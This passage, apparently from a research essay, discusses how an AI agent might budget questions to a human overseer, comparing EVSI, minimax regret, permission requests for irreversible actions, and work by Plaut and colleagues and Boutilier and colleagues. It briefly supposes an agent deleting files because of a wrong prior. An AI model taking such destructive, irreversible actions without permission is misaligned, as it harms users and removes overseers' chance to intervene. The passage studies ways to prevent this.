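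The designer could fill the share for severe cases by ranking questions by the loss an answer might prevent, ignoring probability, as minimax regret does. The designer would have to limit which harms count, since one can always imagine a worse one. A simpler version is to require permission for every irreversible action. If such actions are as rare as the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample, the agent would make about one request per 125 actions, few enough that people might keep reading them. This would work only if the agent recognized which actions were irreversible.

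The closest theoretical support comes from Plaut and colleagues, whose agent asks a mentor both random questions and questions about unfamiliar situations. Random questions make up most of their limit on the total. When a single number describes each situation, the limit for a million steps allows about 32,000 random questions and 1,000 about unfamiliar situations, again ignoring constants. The random questions teach the agent what the mentor usually does, and the others cover situations where that knowledge doesn't apply. But the agent doesn't use EVSI to choose either kind of question, and the result is a worst-case proof, not a test with people.

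CLEAT also reserves a share of its questions for coverage, but only during training. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues suggested a different combination, which they left for future work. It would use probabilities to choose the questions and minimax regret to make the final decision, so a wrong prior could waste questions but couldn't by itself make the agent delete the files. None of these three examples compares a mixed budget with EVSI alone for preferences that are both rare and serious, so a designer can't use them to decide how large the reserved share should be.
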